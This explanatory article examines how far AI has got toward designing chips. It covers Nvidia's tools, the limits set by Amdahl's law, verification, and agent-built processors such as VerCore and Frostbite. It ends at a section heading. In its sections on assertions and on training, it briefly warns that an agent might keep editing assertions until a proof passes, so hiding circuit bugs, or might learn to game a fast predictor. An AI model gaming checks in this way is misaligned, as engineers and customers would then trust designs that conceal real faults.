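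Nvidia has announced more projects since the remark spread in April. Its programme for July's Design Automation Conference, the industry's main meeting on EDA, includes a talk on *TOPCELL* and another on agents that improve ABC, a synthesis program (NVIDIA, 2026). The ABC project would use AI to rewrite a design tool, whereas PrefixRL uses AI to design a circuit. A better synthesis program could improve every block it processes.

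SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports that on 26 July Nvidia added physical simulation software to its Agent Toolkit, a set of components for building AI agents, so agents can now start simulations themselves. The product is as much for other companies' engineers as for Nvidia's own, and the announcement gives no example of an Nvidia chip whose design it has sped up. Nvidia has separately trained an open language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, to write and repair RTL. The company also says it is the first customer to use Cadence's ChipStack agent to verify its designs.

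Nvidia's clearest figure for verification is still the speed-up of up to 1.5 times on its Vera processor, which comes from a better processor and tuned software, not from AI. Nvidia says GPUs and AI have sped up many other parts of chip design, but simulation and formal verification still depend heavily on fast individual processor cores.

### What NVCell and PrefixRL have in common

NVCell and PrefixRL each do a narrow job that a computer can score quickly. A rule checker counts the violations in a cell, and synthesis software measures an adder in about half a minute. The programs can therefore make a vast number of attempts, most of them bad, without anyone having to check them.

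People define both the task and the score. NVCell starts with a list of the transistors in each cell and the factory's rules. For PrefixRL, engineers decided that the circuit should be an adder, how wide it should be and how to represent it as a grid. The correcting procedure runs after every move and always leaves a circuit that adds properly, so the agent only has to make it smaller or faster. Most of a GPU's RTL has no such procedure, so engineers must use verification to find out whether it is correct.

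ChipNeMo has no comparable automatic score for its explanations, so Liu and colleagues needed people to rate them. In daily use, the engineer who asked the question has to judge the answer.

The architecture agents can presumably score a configuration by simulating how fast it runs a set of programs and estimating its area and power, but someone still has to choose the programs.

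## Why do faster steps not add up to an automatic chip?

Making one step of a project faster saves time only on that step, so the gain for the whole project depends on how much of the work the step represented. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts this into a formula:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that a tool makes faster, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. However large s is, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

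One of Nvidia's own tools is a small example of this effect. In 2022, Dally described a job that AI had cut from three hours to three seconds, which seems to be the prediction of voltage drop. Halepete gives the same two times in his Nvidia slides, *Accelerating the Design of Next Generation Computing Systems with GPUs* (2022), but adds that the job takes 18 minutes with data preparation included. The whole job is therefore only ten times as fast, although the prediction itself is 3,600 times as fast. Halepete also reports that NVCell, which could already draw most cells in minutes, had doubled overall productivity.

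### The sums for a whole GPU

Redrawing the cell library by hand accounts for only about 0.22 percent of the 3,000 person-years that a new GPU reportedly takes, so p is about 0.0022. Even if NVCell took no time, the speedup would be about 1.002, and the total would fall only to about 2,993 person-years.

The figure of 3,000 person-years comes from the list of numbers published with *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. The university's account of the lecture, NUS Newsroom's *The engine behind the AI revolution* (2026), supports the scale but not the exact number. It reports Dally's speculation that AI might one day help design chips and so reduce a process that now takes thousands of man-years. Even if a GPU took only 1,000 person-years, the library would still be less than 1 percent of the work.

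Nvidia's newer AI agents have saved more labour than that. Nvidia says they completed over 16 years' worth of hardware engineering in a single year, including troubleshooting, reviewing verification plans and answering more than a million queries. Sixteen years is about 0.5 percent of 3,000 person-years, and the agents presumably worked on several chips. The company doesn't explain how it counted the years.

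Speeding up verification could save much more time. *AI Agents for Design and Verification*, a slide deck from ChipAgents, which sells such agents, puts verification at 60 percent of project time. Suppose AI made all of it 40 times faster, a factor that Cadence has publicised. The whole project would then be about 2.4 times as fast (1/(0.4 + 0.015)). If verification took no time at all, the project would still be only 2.5 times as fast.

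Other estimates of verification's share range from well under half to more than two thirds. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, which covers a 2022 industry survey, gives about 70 percent. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports roughly half in the latest edition of that survey, by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group. The method of recruiting participants changed in 2024, so the lower figure doesn't show that verification's share is shrinking. The IBS estimate for a 2-nanometre chip implies 37 percent, but that is a share of cost excluding software, not of time.

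| Estimate | Verification's share | Project speedup if verification is 40 times faster | Project speedup if verification takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBS, by cost | 37% | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Verification Academy, 2026 survey | about 50% | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| ChipAgents | 60% | 2.41 | 2.50 |
| SemiWiki, 2022 survey | about 70% | 3.15 | 3.33 |

Dally's skiing trip would require a far greater speedup, about 270-fold, to finish an 18-month project in two days. Any work that people still did at their old pace would have to fit into those two days, even if everything else were instantaneous.

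### What the arithmetic leaves out

The labour saved on a step does not determine how much sooner the chip arrives. If no other work can proceed until the cell library is ready, producing the library overnight means the chip arrives almost ten months sooner, although it saves only 0.2 percent of the labour. If the RTL team needs those ten months anyway, the chip arrives no sooner. Verification also overlaps with design, so a large cut in verification time may shorten the schedule by less than the formula suggests.

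The formula also applies only if the amount of work stays the same, but a team with faster tools may try more designs or run more tests. Tom's Hardware notes that AI lets Nvidia's engineers explore more options than before, so some of the benefit may be a better GPU rather than an earlier one.

Amdahl's law limits what a company can gain by speeding up only some steps. It doesn't rule out an automatic chip, because the limit would disappear if AI could speed up every step, including the decisions between them. Whether Dally is right therefore depends on how hard the remaining steps are to automate, and verification is the largest of them.

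### Why verification takes so long

Testing every pair of inputs to a 64-bit adder would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion pairs a second. An adder is an easy case, because its answer depends only on its current inputs. Most blocks also store information, so a bug may appear only after a particular sequence of events.

Suppose a block counts clock cycles with a 40-bit counter, and a bug makes the block misbehave when the counter overflows and returns to zero. The counter overflows after about 1.1 trillion cycles. A finished chip running at one gigahertz would reach that count in 18 minutes, so a customer would soon find the bug.

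Simulation lets engineers inspect every signal, but it is so slow that it would probably miss the bug if the counter started at zero. Emulation uses special hardware and is faster, but according to Siemens (2026), neither method gets beyond millions of cycles, or at best a few billion, in a practical amount of time.

Engineers can go further with prototypes built from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. Siemens, which sells such a system, announced in April 2026 that Nvidia had used it to run tens of trillions of cycles in a few days. That many cycles would easily reach the overflow. But a chip running at one gigahertz completes ten trillion cycles in less than three hours, and an AI processor may run for years.

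Formal verification can find the bug without waiting for the counter, because it considers every value the counter could hold. It can also verify the adder. For a ripple-carry design, the software can prove that one column gives the right sum and carry for all eight combinations of its three input bits. If every column is right and passes its carry to the next, the whole adder is right. Large multipliers don't break down into such simple pieces, which is one reason the proof software runs out of capacity on them.

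With any of these methods, someone must think of what to check. An engineer who suspects a problem at overflow can start the simulated counter just below its limit and see the bug within a few cycles, but one who doesn't suspect it may never write that test, or the property for the formal tool to prove. Faster machines only partly make up for such omissions.

Checking a chip's layout differs from checking its behaviour because the factory has already written down the layout rules. In *Taming Advanced Node Physical Verification*, a Synopsys blog post, Kanagaratnam (2026) describes how Nvidia wanted all the final layout checks on a very large GPU done within 24 hours. Synopsys's software met that target. Nvidia's designs now exceed 100 billion transistors, so size can't be the only reason that checking a chip's behaviour takes so long.

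After finding a failure, engineers also have to work out its cause. In the 2022 survey, verification engineers spent more time on this debugging than on any other activity. Foster, Siemens's chief scientist for verification, warns that debugging varies so much between projects that managers struggle to plan for it. According to an older talk that SemiWiki covered, debugging takes 47 percent of verification time. If verification is 60 percent of a project, instant debugging would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast.

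### How often the first chip works

Despite this effort, most chips need correction after manufacture. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5 percent of the 320 respondents working on chips other than FPGAs, or about 16 people, reported that their first silicon was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4 percent in 2024.

The survey had especially many participants from processor and AI accelerator projects, which are among the hardest to verify, and Siemens sells verification tools. The company says the data doesn't show that any one factor is responsible. Logic errors are still a major reason for making a new version of a chip, but respondents also reported problems with firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip), security, power and timing. An AI that wrote perfect RTL would prevent only some of these failures.

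### Tests, assertions and proofs written by AI

In the same survey, reported in Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of the 604 participants said they used AI beyond trials, but only 9 percent described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 82.8 percent figure doesn't mean that most teams use agents. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results, rather than cost.

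Researchers have made clear progress on testbenches, the programs that feed inputs to a design and check its outputs. Xu and colleagues describe three systems that build on one another:

- AutoBench has a language model write the test inputs and the checking code separately. The checking code is in Python, which models write more reliably than Verilog. About 52 percent of its testbenches passed the researchers' evaluation.
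- CorrectBench also generates several imperfect designs from the same specification. If a testbench disagrees with most of them, the testbench itself is probably wrong, and the model revises it. This raised the pass rate to 70 percent.
- ConfiBench combines several testbenches and leaves out some test scenarios. It reached 72 percent.

CorrectBench's method depends on the designs containing different mistakes. If the model misreads a sentence of the specification the same way every time, the designs and the testbench will match but all be wrong. Xu and colleagues also say that reaching full coverage and finding all the corner cases, the rare combinations of events in which many bugs occur, are not yet solved problems.

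Other researchers use language models to write assertions, which are short formal statements about how a circuit must behave. For example, every request must receive an acknowledgement within three clock cycles. Models often refer to the wrong signals or leave out the timing. To deal with this, *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) presents an agent that first uses search and a formal tool to gather information about the design. The agent then writes assertions, tries to prove them with the formal tool and revises them based on the result, for up to three rounds. The search, the formal tool's information about the design and the repeated proofs each improved the results.

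Repairing assertions this way is risky because a failed proof means that either the assertion or the circuit is wrong, and the formal tool can't determine which. If an agent keeps changing the assertion until the proof succeeds, it may remove the only evidence of a bug in the circuit.

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) shows how much these systems still need from people. Spec2Assertion writes assertions from a specification before any RTL exists, but measuring their quality requires a reference design already known to be correct. Evaluating ChatSVA, a group of four specialised agents tested on 24 designs, also requires one. A company can have such a reference for a benchmark, but not for a new block it is designing.

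SuperSAGA has been tried on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and needs a verification plan that people have reviewed. Saarthi covers more of the process. It turns a plan into assertions, tries to prove them, makes repairs when the tool finds a counterexample, and works towards full coverage. When its agents get stuck in a loop, a person has to step in. This may be rare enough to save a great deal of labour, but the process still could not be left to run unattended, as Dally would like.

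Companies report larger gains. ChipAgents says its tools took 80 percent less time in a test on OpenTitan, and that it has tried using them to find the causes of bugs in blocks of up to 100,000 lines of RTL. Its slides don't give enough detail to tell which tasks the saving covers. If it covered all verification, and verification is 60 percent of a project, the whole project would be about 1.9 times as fast.

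### A proof is only as good as the specification

Suppose an image-processing chip stores brightness as a number from 0 to 255, and its specification requires an eight-bit adder that drops any final carry. Adding 100 to a pixel of brightness 200 should give white. The correct total, 300, doesn't fit in eight bits, so the adder returns 44 and the pixel turns nearly black. A formal tool will still prove that the adder meets its specification for all 65,536 input pairs, because the error is in the specification, which should have required an adder that stops at 255.

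An AI could catch this mistake because designers have known about it for decades, but a mistake about something nobody wrote down is harder to catch. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block is correct, the formal properties hold and the software boots correctly in emulation. The failures come from interactions between hardware, software and power that different teams checked separately or that no one stated as a requirement.

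In the 2022 survey, incorrect or changed specifications were among the causes of functional flaws, along with design errors. Xu and colleagues suggest using language models to look for contradictions and gaps in the specification before design begins. That could help a great deal, but when a sentence has two sensible readings, someone has to decide which one the customer wants. Even VerCore, the small processor designed by Verkor's agent, needed a tight specification.

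A clear, consistent specification can also describe a bad design. In the Singapore lecture, Dally described SCNN, an experimental chip that tried to save energy by skipping zeros in a neural network. It multiplied all the nonzero values first, then worked out where each result belonged. That second step used a lot of energy, partly because the results had more bits than the inputs, and Dally now calls the approach almost exactly the wrong one. He spent four or five years looking for a practical way to skip zeros. A proof that SCNN worked as specified would not have shortened the search, though good estimates of its energy use might have.

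### Automatic checking also helps AI learn

All this checking arguably makes chip design unusually suitable for AI, since an AI that writes legal advice or a marketing plan has no comparable checks. NVCell and PrefixRL both relied on quick automatic scores. Formal tools can give even more useful feedback, because a counterexample shows the exact sequence of inputs that breaks a property.

Such feedback could also make up for a shortage of examples. Xu and colleagues point out that public hardware code is much scarcer than public software code, and that few datasets pair a specification with a correct design. A model that can check its own attempts can produce some of these examples itself.

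Learning by trial and error works best when each design can be checked quickly. PrefixRL needed about 35 seconds to measure a 64-bit adder, so one processor could score roughly 2,500 designs a day. A large GPU has hundreds of different partitions, each with millions of cells, and Halepete reported in 2022 that taking one partition from synthesis through routing took days. If each pass took three days, an agent would get about 120 attempts a year on each set of machines. It could use a fast predictor instead, but it might then learn to produce designs whose predicted results are better than their actual ones.

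An agent trained with automatic checks also learns only what those checks measure. If it were trained on the brightness adder's flawed specification, it would learn to produce the wrong adder. AI may therefore soon do very well at designing blocks that have a precise specification and a fast test, but improve much more slowly at deciding what a GPU should do. There is enough work in designing such blocks that automating it would still change the industry.

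### Handing work from one stage to the next

An agent can succeed at its own task and still produce a result that the next tool can't use. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, a review of 115 systems that use language models in chip design, which concentrates on the handoffs between stages. Place and route, for example, needs the netlist, the timing limits, the cell library and the factory's data, and all of them must belong to the same version of the design.

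Suppose the architects give an adder two clock cycles to finish, and an engineer records this in the file of timing limits. Later the team changes the RTL so that another unit reads the answer after one cycle, but nobody updates the file. Ordinary RTL simulation ignores the delays of individual gates, so it finds nothing wrong. The timing check still uses the two-cycle limit, so it passes too. The finished chip reads the answer before it is ready.

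Experienced engineers know to look for such mismatches, and a program could catch many of them automatically. Liu, Han and colleagues propose a common protocol for agents, with records of where each file came from and which version it belongs to. This seems more manageable than writing a good specification, because much of it is bookkeeping. Research on such agents is also growing quickly. The review found one system from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026.

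The more parts a chip has, the harder it is to get them all right. If a GPU had 200 partitions and an agent got each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance of getting all of them right would be about 13 percent, assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches them. Good checks would improve the odds, so the errors that pass every check matter most.

Xu and colleagues see a subtler difficulty in keeping a design's meaning the same as it passes from text to code to gates. They add that general-purpose agents are slow and expensive for this work because they must keep rereading long instructions. They recommend using agents to interpret specifications and plan repairs, and conventional software for simulation and synthesis.

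### The system around the core function

A chip's central calculation may be only a small part of its design, as with Dally's bioinformatics chip. An AI that wrote the Verilog for that calculation in a second would save only one afternoon.

Much of the difficulty in designing the surrounding memory system and network comes from the energy needed to move data. In his lecture, Dally said that reading a word from a small nearby memory takes about 5 picojoules. Reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50, of which 45 are used to carry the address and data back and forth. Reading it from memory off the chip takes about ten times more energy still. Designers must therefore decide where to keep each piece of data and how to move it, and these decisions affect the arithmetic units, the layout and the software together. Testing the arithmetic alone would show almost nothing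 about whether those decisions were good.

Networks can also fail when every part meets its specification. For example, four routers in a ring may each have a full buffer and a message that has to travel two stops. Each router waits for the next one to make room, so no message can move and the chip freezes. Designers can prevent this deadlock, for instance by forbidding certain routes, but they have to consider the whole network to do it. A large GPU has many such interactions among its memories, processors and links to other chips.

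Dally told the Singapore audience that "hardware design still requires substantial human creativity", according to NUS Computing. PrefixRL's adders show that software can also produce designs no engineer would have drawn, but engineers chose its task and how its designs were scored. For a new memory system, engineers would first have to decide which programs it should serve, how much of the chip it should occupy and what to give up elsewhere.

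## Has an AI agent already designed a whole processor?

Yes, Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, took a small processor core called VerCore from a short text to a finished layout without an engineer stepping in. Verkor ran the experiment in December 2025 and published it on 11 March 2026, shortly before Dally said automatic GPU design was a long way off.

### The task

The agent started from a 219-word requirements document for VerCore. The processor had to run RISC-V, a free public instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can carry out). It had to support the basic 32-bit integer instructions, known as RV32I, and an extension called Zmmul that adds multiplication but not division. The document also specified the general structure, in which VerCore would take instructions in order, start at most one per clock cycle, and handle each in five stages.

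A processor with such a pipeline fetches one instruction while it decodes the one before, does the arithmetic for a third, reads or writes memory for a fourth and stores the result of a fifth. Ideally it finishes an instruction every cycle, but it sometimes has to wait for data or discard work, so Krishna and colleagues set a limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction. They also asked for a clock rate of 1.6 gigahertz and the best possible score on CoreMark, a small benchmark program.

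Verkor gave the agent the RISC-V manuals, a compiler and Spike, a program that simulates how a RISC-V processor should behave. The agent used OpenROAD, a set of open-source tools, for synthesis and layout, with ASAP7, a PDK that models a 7-nanometre node. Spike was probably the most valuable of these, because it supplied the correct result for every instruction in every test program.

### Proposal, review and tests

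Before writing any Verilog, Design Conductor wrote and reviewed a proposal describing what each stage does and how the stages pass results to one another. For the multiplier, a sub-agent traced seven situations cycle by cycle, such as a multiplication followed by an addition that needs its result. The sub-agent approved the design "with minor concerns", although it had classed two of the concerns as major. Design Conductor revised the proposal throughout the project, even after place and route had shown how fast the finished layout would run.

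Next, the agent wrote the processor's modules, each with its own testbench, and fixed each module until it passed. Then it built a test for the whole processor. The test ran a program on VerCore's RTL, compared the register contents and memory accesses with Spike's, and reported any difference. The agent ran this test with many programs, including MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, and CoreMark.

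### A bug in the pipeline

One of these tests exposed a mistake in how VerCore handled jumps. The program jumped from address 0x2008 to 0x2020, so the processor should have skipped everything in between. But a pipeline fetches the next instruction before it finishes the current one, so the instruction after the jump, at 0x200C, was already in the pipeline. The processor then has to flush that instruction, marking it as invalid so that it has no effect.

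At the third register write, Spike put 0x3224 into register 2, while VerCore put 0x300C into register 5. To find out why they differed, the agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table and searched it with Python. It traced the wrong value to the instruction at 0x200C, which adds the constant 0x1000 to its own address and stores the sum, 0x300C, in register 5.

The table also showed that the processor had detected the jump, since the signal for a taken branch was on. One clock cycle later, the unwanted instruction was still moving through the pipeline, and after two more cycles its result reached the register. The agent concluded that the flush logic was broken. After a diagnosis like this, it usually proposed a fix, made the change and ran the test again.

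This bug is ordinary for a first version of a pipeline, but the agent traced a wrong number to its cause without help. Verification engineers spend more time on that kind of debugging than on anything else. Spike made the search much easier by showing exactly where VerCore first went wrong. For a new GPU, someone would first have to write an executable model to compare the design with.

### Making it faster

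Once the test programs ran correctly, the agent worked on speed by reading the timing reports, changing the RTL and running the layout tools again. Much of this work concerned forwarding, which is extra wiring that sends a result straight to where the next instruction needs it. Without it, an instruction that uses a sum computed by the previous one would have to wait for the sum to reach its register in the fifth stage. The agent's early versions of this wiring often produced paths that were too slow for the clock, and it recognized the problem only after reading the timing results.

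The agent also had to choose how early the processor should decide whether to take a branch. Deciding early wastes one cycle after each taken branch instead of two, but it adds a comparison to a path that is already slow. Design Conductor took versions of both kinds to GDSII and chose the early decision, as the designers of MIPS, a well-known early processor of this type, had done. Human engineers would more often settle such a question with estimates, because a second complete layout would take them too long.

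The agent designed a four-stage Booth-Wallace multiplier, a fast and well-known type that adds many partial products in parallel. The multiplier runs at 2.57 gigahertz on its own. The requirements document did not specify this design or the early branch decision.

### What came out

After 12 hours, VerCore ran at 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5 percent short of the 1.6-gigahertz target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Its area without caches was 2,809 square micrometres. Krishna and colleagues stopped the agent after it had used a certain number of tokens, so a longer run might have come closer to the target. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that the agent used "many tens of billions" of tokens, a large number for so small a design.

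Krishna and colleagues compare VerCore's CoreMark score with that of the Intel Celeron SU2300, a laptop processor that they date to 2011. One Tom's Hardware reader doubted the comparison, because a core that starts one instruction at a time and has no caches ought to be much slower. CoreMark is a single small program, and VerCore ran it with a simulated memory that seems to respond immediately. The requirements document specifies that the core sends signals 20 percent of the way into a clock cycle and receives responses at 70 percent. Real caches, which still have to be designed, would therefore have half a cycle, or about a third of a nanosecond, to respond.

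Verkor overstated the layout's readiness when it described it as ready for tape-out. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, ASAP7 is an academic kit from Arizona State University and Arm Research. It is based on predictions of what a 7-nanometre node would be like, and no factory makes chips by its rules. To manufacture VerCore, Verkor would have to repeat synthesis and layout with a real factory's kit and pass that factory's checks. The company had not made a chip when news outlets covered VerCore in spring 2026. It planned to release the source code and to show the processor running on an FPGA at the Design Automation Conference in July.

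### Can VerCore run Linux?

Krishna and colleagues call VerCore "Linux-capable" in their title, but its instruction set, RV32I with Zmmul, makes it doubtful that it can run Linux in the usual sense. Linux normally relies on atomic instructions, which read and change a memory location in one uninterruptible step, and on virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's data. VerCore's instruction set has neither, as the technology blog devtake points out. The requirements document also doesn't mention an interrupt input, which an operating system normally needs to regain control from a running program.

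Verkor told Tom's Hardware that VerCore can run, in simulation, a variant of uClinux, a version of Linux for processors without virtual memory. VerCore can't run an ordinary Linux system.

### Where the agent went wrong

Krishna and colleagues report that the agent sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if it were ordinary software, which runs one line after another. Lines of Verilog describe pieces of hardware that all work at the same time, so the number of lines has little to do with speed. A single line that adds two 64-bit numbers can produce a much slower path than ten lines of simple logic. Yet the agent once argued that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path in the chip. The timing reports eventually led it to correct such errors, but this used extra time and tokens.

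The agent also made mistakes that wasted a lot of effort. When one version missed its timing limit, the agent began major changes to add pipeline stages before looking for a simpler explanation.

When the requirements didn't limit the average number of cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches and forwarding. When the limit was included, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and checked that it met the limit. A good human designer would hardly have needed the limit, because the requirements also asked for the highest possible CoreMark score, which slow branches would lower.

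For these reasons, Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects must still guide such systems. According to Tom's Hardware, they say a production-ready chip would need five to ten experts. They also report that Design Conductor fixed functional and timing faults in a more advanced 13-stage, out-of-order processor, and that codebases with millions of lines of Verilog posed no particular problem. They give no measurements for that test.

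### Earlier processors designed by AI

To Krishna and colleagues' knowledge, VerCore is the first complete, working processor that an autonomous agent has taken from specification to GDSII. AInauten's *AI Agent Designs a RISC-V CPU Core From Scratch* describes an earlier project, from 2023, in which researchers used GPT-4 to help design an 8-bit processor and a new instruction set for it. That project, Chip-Chat, led to a small tape-out, but people guided the model closely throughout.

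In the same year, Chinese researchers produced a 32-bit RISC-V processor without a language model. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes how their program learned the processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The program took less than five hours, while people took about 5,000 working hours to design a processor with the same behaviour. The program's processor booted a full Linux kernel and was about as fast as an Intel 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s. Its instruction set included the atomic instructions that VerCore lacks.

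TechPowerUp reported that the Chinese processor was taped out on a 65-nanometre node and runs at 300 megahertz. If so, Tom's Hardware was wrong to write in 2026 that no AI-designed chip had reached physical silicon. However, the method depended on inputs and outputs from existing processors, which a company that wants a new kind of chip does not have. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has since developed QiMeng, a broader AI system for chip design.

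Other researchers have connected language models to layout tools. NL2GDS and AiEDA both turn plain-language descriptions into layouts for application-specific designs and benchmark circuits.

### The second Design Conductor

Some people in the industry objected to VerCore because the language models behind the agent may have seen open-source RISC-V processors during training. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call this objection specious in *Design Conductor 2.0*. It is more reasonable than they allow, because five-stage RISC-V cores are a standard student project and many are online. Their second experiment answers the objection better than dismissing it does.

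In that experiment, a rebuilt agent with language models from April 2026 designed VerTQ, a circuit for running language models. As a model writes text, it stores data about all the earlier words, which takes up a lot of memory. TurboQuant, a Google algorithm, compresses this data to less than a quarter of its size. VerTQ sits between the processor and the memory, compresses the data, and does the calculations that weigh the earlier words against one another. Krishna and colleagues knew of no other hardware for TurboQuant.

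Verkor gave the agent a few hundred words of instructions, the research papers on the algorithm and an existing software version of it. Over about 80 hours, the agent chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and fitted the circuit to a large FPGA at the requested 125 megahertz. The FPGA has four dies, and signals between them are slow, so the agent arranged the circuit to need few such signals. The first Design Conductor had been weak at this kind of planning.

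VerTQ was harder to check than VerCore. Any mismatch between a RISC-V processor and Spike is a bug, but VerTQ works with rounded numbers, so its answers differ slightly from the software's even when nothing is wrong. The agent had to trace each difference to its cause. Most came from reasonable compromises between accuracy and hardware resources, but one came from a bug in a unit that computes exponentials. The agent replaced that unit's formula with a more accurate one.

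The tests were also short. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the agent could test a complete language model with only 64 tokens of context. Krishna and colleagues say more powerful equipment might allow a test with 32,000. They also told the agent to leave out all error handling, which most commercial chips need.

Verkor published three other designs from the second version, and one of them shows how much a human hint can contribute. The agent built an AES encryption circuit for an FPGA and then another for the ASAP7 kit. Krishna and colleagues write that the agent "chose significantly different designs" for the two. But when they asked for the second circuit, they had told the agent that the first one's main component would be too slow and to divide it into many pipeline stages.

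The new agent sometimes behaved oddly. When asked how many floating-point units a design contained, it might spend 20 minutes reviewing the whole codebase before giving an answer it already had. It sometimes proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a layout script would have been enough. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was now the main bottleneck, and the only remedy they offered was for designers to think through the power, performance and area limits before the agent starts. The agent's 80 hours are not much longer than Dally's skiing trip, but he would also need part of the following week to review the result.

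### How far is this from a GPU?

By area, VerCore is tiny. A GPU made of two dies of about 800 square millimetres each would cover about 570,000 times as much.

That ratio greatly overstates the difference in design work. A GPU contains many copies of a processing core that engineers design once. Much of the rest is bought or reused blocks and on-chip memory, which repeats one small cell millions of times. VerTQ shows the effect on a smaller scale. Krishna and colleagues estimate that it would cover 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre node, about 2,000 times VerCore's area, though part of that difference comes from the older node, where every gate is larger. The agent's tokens for VerTQ cost only 12 times as much as for VerCore, and the work took under seven times as long. VerTQ has 5,129 arithmetic units, but the agent did not have to design each one separately.

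Labour is a more useful comparison. The human version of the Chinese processor took about 5,000 hours, and a Tom's Hardware reader who designs chips thought one or two people could do the work on VerCore up to layout. If a GPU takes 3,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each, it needs about 1,200 times as much work as the simple Chinese processor. That is still a large gap, but far smaller than a factor of half a million.

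Labour is an incomplete measure too, because some design work is harder to hand over. Verkor's requirements document specified a fixed instruction set, a standard pipeline and no caches for VerCore. Dally considers the memory system and the network across the chip the hard parts of a design, and VerCore has neither. VerTQ comes somewhat closer because it is designed to manage data on the way to memory, but like VerCore it is only one block for a larger chip.

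### An architecture chosen by agents

In November 2026 another startup, Architect Labs, announced a processor for which AI agents had also chosen the architecture. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) says the agents worked on everything from the instruction set and the compiler to the final layout, without starting from an existing design. Two former Stanford students founded the company. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reports that it has about 18 people, who say they have together taken more than 80 production chips to tape-out.

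Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, an idea from 1990. The program becomes a network of connected nodes, and each step replaces one connected pair of nodes with something else. The pairs never overlap, so the processor can handle them in any order or all at once and still get the same result. A conventional processor needs complicated hardware to detect which instructions it can run together. In one demonstration, a program that places five queens on a five-by-five chessboard takes 3,183 replacements. The longest chain of replacements that must run one after another is 262 steps, so about 12 can run at a time on average.

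The agents compared ideas in simple Python models and wrote a 141-page description of the most promising one. The description was discarded after the first RTL because many of its estimates were far off. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested each against a fast software model of the chip, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). One feature that nobody had requested lets idle parts of the processor take work from busy neighbouring parts and switch off when there is no work to take.

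Architect Labs tested Frostbite on 25 programs, ten of which the agents had used to tune the design. Frostbite averaged 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core across all 25 programs, 6.02 times on those ten, and 3.83 times on the 15 the agents had not seen. The last figure is a better guide to how Frostbite would do on new software.

Even that figure needs some caution. Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, so its power use is estimated from models. The comparison is between four of its processing tiles and one conventional core, which TechSpot describes as a simple in-order design like those that phones use for background tasks. Architect Labs calls it a modern superscalar core, meaning one that can start several instructions per cycle. Both descriptions can be true, but the company won't name the core, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Three of the test programs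 were also 64 times smaller than in the standard benchmark they came from, which may favor Frostbite because it keeps data in small local memories.

Existing software for Intel, AMD or Arm processors will not run on Frostbite, and programmers have to use Vine, a language from another startup. A customer who asked for a faster processor might immediately reject that trade-off. People also chose the 25 programs, and so decided what Frostbite should be good at. Within those limits, the agents made the kind of architectural decisions that the VerCore document had settled in advance, which makes Frostbite stronger evidence against Dally's caution than VerCore alone.

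### Designs that run on hardware

Architect Labs had earlier used its system to design Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models. *Redwood* (2026) describes how two human architects wrote a specification, from which the system produced the RTL, tests, formal proofs and software in under two weeks. A smaller version runs language models with billions of parameters on an FPGA, so the design works on real hardware, not only in simulation. When the architects changed the specification, the system could check and install the new version within 48 hours.

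Architect Labs also says that Redwood would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. This compares the Jetson's measured performance with Redwood's projected performance on an 8-nanometre node. Peddie therefore calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*. Architect Labs expected its first tape-outs on leading-edge nodes before the end of 2026.

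Researchers have also let agents test processors on FPGAs while designing them. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents began with a simple RISC-V core that handles one instruction per cycle. One language model planned and reviewed the changes, and a cheaper one carried them out. The cheaper model's recorded work included 115 simulations and 40 FPGA implementations, but only four runs on the FPGA board. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop.

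*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person, working evenings and weekends with consumer AI products, took a formally checked system from application to tape-out in five weeks. The design was sent for manufacture on a community shuttle, a production run on which many small designs share the cost. Expert teams spent years on earlier systems with comparable proofs. However, the person directed the AI agents throughout the project.

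### Which "end to end" is this?

VerCore meets the least demanding meaning of "end to end", in which an AI takes one small block from text to layout. It also comes close to the strict meaning for a block of that size, because no engineer repaired the design along the way, but it falls short because no factory can make a chip from an ASAP7 layout. Frostbite extends the agents' work back to choosing the architecture, but it hasn't been made into a chip either.

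The five-week project produced a design that a factory could accept, but a person was in charge of the agents. None of these projects has produced a design ready for manufacture without an engineer, and none has attempted a chip on the scale of a commercial GPU.

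## What do Cadence and Synopsys mean by autonomous design?

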